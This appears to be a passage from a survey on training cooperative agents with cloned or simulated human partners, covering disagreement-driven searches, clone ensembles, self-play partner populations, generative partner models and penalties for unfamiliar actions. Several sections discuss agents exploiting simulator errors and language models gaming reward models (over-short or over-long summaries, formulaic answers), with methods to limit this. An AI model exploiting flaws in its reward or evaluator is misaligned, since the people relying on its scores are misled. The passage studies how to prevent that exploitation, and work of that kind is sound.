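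Conversation logs can supply much more data for measuring distance from human behavior. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a simulated user on up to 160,000 sessions with a mental health chatbot, then trained a discriminator to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. They generated eight alternatives to each of the two least convincing user messages in a session and trained the simulator to prefer the most convincing alternative. They repeated this three times, each with a new discriminator.

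Here the adversary is the discriminator, and the goal is to make the simulated users realistic, not to cause harm. Chatbots' failure rates with the final simulator correlated strongly with their failure rates with real users. Such a discriminator reads the conversation so far, so it could also detect a user whose messages look normal individually but not together. A developer could use it to keep a search like Sharma and colleagues' close to real users' behavior, though it would still be unreliable for reactions absent from the logs.

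### Searching for situations where clones disagree

A developer can also search for situations in which nobody knows what people would do. Clones fitted to the same recordings with different random seeds should behave alike where the data are plentiful, and may differ where the data are thin. With K clones Ĥ_1, …, Ĥ_K and their average H̄, the disagreement in situation s is

r(s) = (1/K) Σ_k ½ Σ_b |Ĥ_k(b | s) − H̄(b | s)|.

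Suppose four clones step aside in a blocked corridor 95%, 90%, 60% and 35% of the time. Their average is 70%, and the disagreement is 0.225. In an ordinary situation where the clones choose a certain move 48%, 50%, 50% and 52% of the time, it is 0.01. The search would proceed as follows:

1. Train a policy by reinforcement learning with r(s) as its reward and a randomly chosen clone as its partner.
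2. Save the situations with the most disagreement.
3. Show people how each situation came about, and ask what they would do or let them take over.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain the clones and repeat.

In the earlier corridor example, ten answers would probably expose the clone's error. The policy may also reach situations that no useful agent would create, such as a kitchen full of misplaced plates. Adding the ordinary game score to its reward would keep it closer to the situations that matter.

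It is unclear whether anyone has run this search with clones of people. In the closest work, Dann and colleagues repeatedly train a policy to seek out a simulator's errors, collect real data where that policy goes, and improve the simulator. They prove that, for any policy under consideration, simulated and real returns differ by at most a constant times the reward of the best error-seeking policy. So if even a well-trained error-seeking policy finds little error, none of the policies under consideration can gain much from the simulator's mistakes.

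That guarantee requires the simulator's true error, which disagreement among the clones only approximates. If all four clones stepped aside 90% of the time, their disagreement would be zero and the search would ignore the corridor, even though all four were wrong. Clones without memory would also agree in responding to a tenth cut-in as they would to the first.

Dann and colleagues tested their method on simulated machines rather than people. On five control tasks, it reduced prediction error in the most sensitive regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with a simulator fitted once to biased data. Some of this gain comes from having new data. In a fairer comparison on four tasks, both methods collected a million steps of real experience. Policies trained only in the error-seeking method's simulators came close to the best possible real score on all four, while policies from the ordinary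 simulators failed on three.

A physics engine can provide a million steps quickly. Collecting the same number from Overcooked games with people would take about 42 hours of play. Asking people what they would do in selected situations would take much less time, but their answers about a paused game may differ from what they do when a cook is blocking their way.

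## Ensembles, partner populations and penalties for leaving the data

Edge-case tests and adversarial searches expose an agent's reliance on a clone's errors only after training. Developers can also try to prevent this reliance during training by giving the agent several different partners, or by lowering its reward when it leads the game away from situations that appear in the recorded human play.

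### Three ways to train with several clones

Suppose a developer has fitted K clones, Ĥ_1 to Ĥ_K. The simplest objective is the agent's average return over all of them:

J_avg(π) = (1/K) Σ_k V(π, Ĥ_k).

When training an agent with several clones, the developer draws one at random for each game and keeps it until the end. Drawing a new clone at every step would amount to training with a single clone whose action probabilities are the average of theirs.

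A more cautious developer can train for the return with the worst clone,

J_worst(π) = min_k V(π, Ĥ_k),

or subtract a multiple of the clones' disagreement from the average,

J_pen(π) = J_avg(π) − λ · SD_k[V(π, Ĥ_k)].

SD_k is the standard deviation of the agent's return across the clones, and λ sets its weight. Both objectives require return estimates for every clone, and these estimates change as the agent learns. A version that needs less computation subtracts a multiple of r(s), the disagreement between the clones' action probabilities, from the reward at each step. But it also penalizes disagreements that don't affect the score.

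In the earlier corridor example, ordinary play earns 100 points with any partner. Blocking earns 40 + 90p, where p is the probability that the partner steps aside. People step aside 30% of the time, so blocking earns 67 points with them. The table shows how blocking scores with three clones, first when they disagree and then when they share the same error, with λ = 1:

| Value of blocking | Clones step aside 90%, 80% and 40% of the time | Clones step aside 90%, 88% and 86% of the time |
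|---|---|---|
| Return with each clone | 121, 112, 76 | 121, 119, 117 |
| Average | 103 | 119 |
| Worst clone | 76 | 117 |
| Average minus disagreement | 84 | 118 |

The agent learns to block if the value is above 100. When the clones disagree, training for the average still produces a blocking agent, because two of the three clones step aside far too often. Both cautious objectives favor ordinary play in this case. When the clones share the error, all three objectives favor blocking. Only a λ above 13 would prevent it, and a penalty that large would also rule out many useful actions to which the clones respond slightly differently.

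Caution can also lower the score. If people really stepped aside 80% of the time, blocking would earn 112 points, but an agent trained with the three disagreeing clones and a cautious objective would earn only 100. The worst-clone objective is also sensitive to a single bad clone. If one clone freezes early in every game, the lowest return always comes with that clone, so the agent learns to cook alone.

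### How shared errors limit an ensemble

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze how much averaging helps when errors are correlated. They study language models that judge responses, but the same algebra applies to clones that misestimate an agent's return. If each clone's error has a standard deviation of σ and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

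σ² · (1/K + ρ · (K − 1)/K).

Adding clones shrinks this toward ρσ², but no further. In the earlier selection example, a developer picks the highest-scoring of 20 equally good agents, and each clone's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. The winner's score is then too high by the following amounts:

| Number of clones averaged | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.7 | 18.7 |
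| 3 | 10.8 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 16.0 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 15.6 |

With a correlation of 0.7, ten clones reduce the error only as much as 1.4 independent clones would.

Disagreement among the clones reflects only the part of the error that differs between them. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot reveal an error shared by all judges, because the scores would be the same if that error were part of the true quality. The same applies to clones, so only new evidence from people can reveal an error that all the clones share.

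Afrin and Shihab also show that when errors have thin tails, as in a normal distribution, picking the best of N candidates overstates its quality by at most √(2v · ln N) on average, apart from any constant offset, where v is the variance of the average error. Increasing N from 20 to a million only about doubles this bound. But if the search adapts to earlier scores, the bound holds only if the errors of new candidates still average zero. Reinforcement learning is likely to violate this condition because it moves toward policies whose returns the clones overestimate.

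### Varying seeds, data, players and models

Clones trained with different random seeds can disagree about situations that appear rarely in the recordings, and Knott and colleagues improved their agents by training them with 20 such clones instead of one. But all 20 clones will make the same mistake if the features leave out what people respond to, or if the recorded players never faced the situation.

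Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much different seeds help in a related setting. They used reward models, which predict how highly people would rate a response, to improve language models. To make the reward models, they pretrained five copies of a language model with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same ratings, also with different seeds. On ordinary validation data, the accuracy of the 25 reward models varied by about one percentage point or less.

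The models disagreed more about responses that one of them had selected as the best. Models from the same pretraining run as the selecting model also tended to overrate its choices, while models from other runs rated them lower. Ensembles of five models from different pretraining runs therefore worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single models. Using the ensemble's lowest score was generally worse than using the median, the average, or the average minus the standard deviation.

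Even the more varied ensembles failed where all their members shared an error. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. A small behavior-cloned Overcooked player starts from random weights, so a new seed changes all of its initial weights. Simulated users fine-tuned from the same language model are more like reward models that share a pretraining run.

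Developers can add other kinds of variety, each of which addresses a different source of error:

- **Different games.** Fitting each clone to a different sample of the recordings shows which behavior depends on a few games. But each clone then learns from less data, and none learns about a situation missing from all the games.
- **Different players.** Fitting clones to individual players or groups preserves differences that one clone would average away.
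- **Different kinds of model.** The errors of a hand-built planner come mostly from its designers' assumptions, so they are less likely to match those of a clone. But a clone and a planner can still share a limitation, such as a lack of memory.

Modeling players separately can also help an agent learn to adapt. Suppose an agent and its partner meet ten times in a corridor, and that 30% of people always step aside while the rest never do. Each meeting earns 10 points if the agent plays normally, 13 if it blocks and the partner steps aside, and 4 if it blocks and the partner does not. An agent that blocks once and continues only if the partner steps aside earns 130 points with the first group and 94 with the second. Its average is 104.8, compared with 100 for always playing normally. An agent trained with a single clone that steps aside at random 30% of the time would never learn this policy,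 because blocking that clone always earns less on average than playing normally.

For conversational assistants, an easy way to add variety is to give one language model many personas. Suh and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning the model on real users' messages, using the WildBench checklists. The assistant trained with a plain prompted user beat the original assistant in 55.4% of comparisons. Using real opening messages raised this to 59.9%, and adding personas raised it to 61.3%. But the assistant trained with personas won 51.0% of comparisons against the one trained with real openings alone, a lead within the margin of error. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user beat the original in 68.4% of comparisons.

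A larger model did not clearly improve the persona-based user, but enlarging the fine-tuned user from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate to 75.0%. The personas change the instructions, but the same language model writes every message, so its tendencies can persist across personas. Zeng and colleagues found that their agents generalized better after training with a higher-temperature user, and they suggest using different language models as users.

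### Populations of self-play partners

Partners do not have to imitate recorded people at all. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind introduced a method called fictitious co-play:

1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, with different random seeds.
2. Save each agent before training, when it earns half its final score, and at the end.
3. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent with them, drawing a partner at random for each game.

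The seeds provide different conventions, such as walking around the kitchen clockwise or counterclockwise. The saved versions provide different levels of skill at no extra training cost. To see which kind of variety mattered, the researchers removed the earlier versions or varied the partners' network size and memory. The table shows the average number of soups delivered in a 540-step game:

| Variety among training partners | With a held-out clone | With other self-play agents | With untrained agents |
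|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Seeds and networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Seeds and earlier versions | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| All three | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

Adding earlier versions of the training partners more than doubled the score with the held-out clone. The tests with other agents favor this method, because those agents included untrained and half-trained ones like the training partners. But the earlier versions also clearly helped in games with people. People stand still much of the time, and an agent trained only with experts rarely encounters a partner that does.

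Adding more partners of the same kind helped only up to a point. Increasing the number of self-play agents from 4 to 32 raised average deliveries with the held-out clone from 8.4 to 10.6, but increasing it to 128 raised the average only to 10.8.

### A generative model of partners

A population contains a fixed number of partners, and people may play in ways that fall between them. GAMMA, the method of Liang and colleagues, instead trains a model that can generate new partners. The model is a variational autoencoder with two parts. An encoder reads a game τ and summarizes a player's style as a list of 16 numbers, z, known as a latent variable. A decoder predicts the player's next action b_t from z and the game so far, h_t. Training maximizes

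E_{z∼q(z|τ)}[Σ_t log p(b_t | z, h_t)] − β · KL(q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I)),

where q is the encoder's distribution over styles and p is the decoder's prediction. The first term is the same log-likelihood that ordinary cloning maximizes, except that the prediction can now depend on style. The second term keeps the styles close to a standard normal distribution, N(0, I). As a result, a random draw from that distribution usually gives the decoder a style it can turn into sensible play.

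Liang and colleagues trained the model on 100,000 games between simulated cooks. They then drew a new z for each training game, froze the resulting partner, and trained the agent with PPO. This training aims to maximize the agent's average return over a practically unlimited number of partners.

Liang and colleagues also used a small amount of human data to make the partners more like people. They ran recorded human games through the encoder and averaged the resulting styles to get z̄. They then drew new partners from N(z̄, I), which is centered on human play but has the same spread as before. They fine-tuned the model on the human games as well. In an early test with people on the harder layout, agents scored 103.8 when only the decoder had been fine-tuned and 34.1 when both the decoder and encoder had been. They attributed the failure to too little human data, and a stronger penalty on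 the styles later fixed it in simulation.

In the main study, 80 people played one-minute games with the agents. The comparison included three simulated populations. One came from fictitious co-play, and another from maximum-entropy training (MEP), which rewards variety within the population. The third came from CoMeDi, which looks for partners with incompatible conventions. The table shows average scores with people:

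| Source of partners | Counter Circuit: direct training | Counter Circuit: generative model | Harder layout: direct training | Harder layout: generative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human data only | 53.5 (one clone) | 59.7 | 85.3 (one clone) | 77.5 |
| MEP and human data | Not tested | 91.1 | Not tested | 93.1 |

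Combining simulated and human data produced the highest scores on both layouts. Liang and colleagues write that this beat the most competitive earlier methods by 60% and 43%, but the scores in their table imply leads of 20% and 9%, and the 9% lead is not significant.

The human data added an estimated 10 points on Counter Circuit and 5 on the harder layout, based on a rough comparison of the two agents whose generative models used the MEP population. Given the reported standard errors, the 5-point difference could easily be chance.

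A generative model can also miss strategies that are absent from its training games. The harder layout allows onion or tomato soup, but the CoMeDi partners never learned to use tomatoes. The generative model trained on their games did not produce partners that used tomatoes either, and agents trained with it did poorly with people.

### The dispute over human data

Strouse and colleagues tested their agents with 114 people on all five original layouts. People delivered significantly more soups with the fictitious co-play agent than with the clone-trained agent (p < 0.001), and they slightly preferred it as a partner (p = 0.047). This suggests that human data are unnecessary if the simulated partners are varied enough.

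Liang and colleagues found the opposite for the same two methods. Their clone-trained agent scored about twice as much as the fictitious co-play agent on Counter Circuit and two and a half times as much on the harder layout. On the harder layout, it also beat every other agent that trained without a generative model. But on Counter Circuit, agents trained directly with the MEP and CoMeDi populations did better than the clone-trained agent.

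This may be because each study tested a relatively weak version of the method that lost. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per layout and used half of them for the training clone, whereas Carroll and colleagues had about eight games for each clone. Liang and colleagues used 8 self-play agents instead of 32 for fictitious co-play. They trained the final fictitious co-play agent for 100 million steps instead of a billion, but trained agents that used human data for 150 million.

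The choice of kitchen probably matters too. Yu, Gao and colleagues point out in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* that self-play partners all pursue the game's official reward, while people have preferences of their own. In one of their kitchens, onion soup is the best choice and mixed soups earn nothing, but some people still like to cook tomatoes. Agents trained with ordinary populations kept adding onions to pots that already contained tomatoes. Training more partners from different random seeds would not fix this, because they would all have the same goal.

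Yu, Gao and colleagues instead trained some of the partners to pursue hidden preferences in addition to the usual goal. In a study with 60 people, their agent scored about the same as agents trained with other methods in two simple kitchens, but significantly higher in Counter Circuit. In a sample game with a scripted partner that kept adding tomatoes to the pots, their agent earned 300 points, while three agents trained with other populations earned between 0 and 20. They also removed near-duplicate partners, because keeping them lowered the agent's scores in two of the three kitchens tested.

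Human data may therefore be most useful in games where people want different things or can choose between several strategies. Developers can learn from recordings which preferences are common, but have to guess if they use only simulated partners. Inexact guesses can still help. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trained agents with varied, suboptimal partners, which improved scores and reduced collisions in games with 40 people.

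Zhang and colleagues developed a method that varies both the partners and the kitchens. They trained the partners by self-play in computer-generated kitchens and saved early, middle and late versions of each. A new agent then practiced with these partners in many kitchens. It also learned to predict the next state of the game, which requires anticipating what the partner will do.

This agent had the best average return with people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, although it had never trained in either. The four competing methods that used a single kitchen had trained separately in each. The variety of kitchens and the prediction task are more likely causes than greater variety among the partners, whose behavior varied slightly less than that of the other populations by Zhang and colleagues' measure. Removing the prediction task lowered scores with unfamiliar AI partners. The study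 does not resolve the dispute because it did not include an agent trained with human data.

### Penalties for leaving the data

A developer can also leave the clone as it is and discourage the agent from going where the clone is unreliable. The agent then maximizes

V(π, Ĥ) − λ · E[Σ_t u(s_t, a_t)],

where u measures how unfamiliar a situation and action are compared with the recordings. It could come from a discriminator or from the clones' disagreement. This differs from the penalty of Dizdarević and colleagues, which kept the partner close to human play. Here the penalty applies to the agent.

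In the corridor example, an agent paired with the clone earns 21 more points by blocking than by ordinary play. Suppose the blocking agent spends 40 of 400 steps in blocked corridors, while recorded players spend about one. A penalty of 0.6 points for each of those steps lowers the agent's score by 24 points, so ordinary play becomes the better choice. The developer can apply this penalty without knowing how people react to blocking, because it depends only on how rare blocking is in the recordings.

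Language model developers already use a similar penalty to keep the model close to the version they started with. Eisenstein and colleagues found that this penalty and reward-model ensembles complement each other. The penalty limits how far the model can exploit an error, while the ensemble removes some errors.

The best-documented case with real customers comes from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. In *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) built simulated customers from about 400 million records of Taobao searches and trained a search engine with them. They trained the simulated customers to fool a discriminator that compared simulated interactions with real ones, so the customers were not strictly clones.

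They noticed that the simulation was more accurate when the new search engine behaved like the old one, and that a powerful learning algorithm could do well in simulation but poorly on the real site. The search engine's action a is a list of numbers that determines how it ranks products. In the records, most of these lists had a small norm ‖a‖, meaning that the numbers were close to zero. Shi and colleagues therefore reduced the reward for larger actions:

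r′(s, a) = r(s, a) / (1 + ρ · max(‖a‖ − μ, 0)).

With the paper's settings of ρ = 1 and μ = 0.01, a purchase that normally earns a reward of 1 keeps the full reward if the norm is at most 0.01, but earns only 0.5 if the norm is 1.01. On the live site, the search engine trained with this penalty always produced more sales than the one trained without it.

The penalized search engine also beat two supervised methods that learned directly from the records. Customers bought something on 10.1% of the result pages it showed, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for those methods. These figures measure the whole approach, not the penalty alone. An action's norm is a crude measure of its familiarity, because a small action can still differ from anything in the records.

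Newer methods come mostly from offline reinforcement learning, which trains an agent from a fixed set of recordings. Such an agent can wrongly predict high rewards for actions that the recordings do not contain. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) addresses this by training the agent to assign low values to impossible actions, so that the rewards it predicts decrease outside the range of the data. The paper compares the method with ten others on simulated mazes, robot hands and walking machines, but not with people. The method would need changes for Overcooked, where all six actions are always possible and the danger comes from unfamiliar situations with a partner.

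Any such penalty may make the agent miss good behavior that people never showed. If people did step aside 90% of the time in the corridor, the penalty of 0.6 points per step would reduce the team's score by 21 points per game. In Counter Circuit, cooks do better if they pass onions over the counter, but a small group of recorded players might never discover this. The penalty would then discourage passing onions just as it discourages blocking. A developer could let a few people play with an agent that passes onions, add those games to the recordings, and lower the penalty for passing if people respond well.
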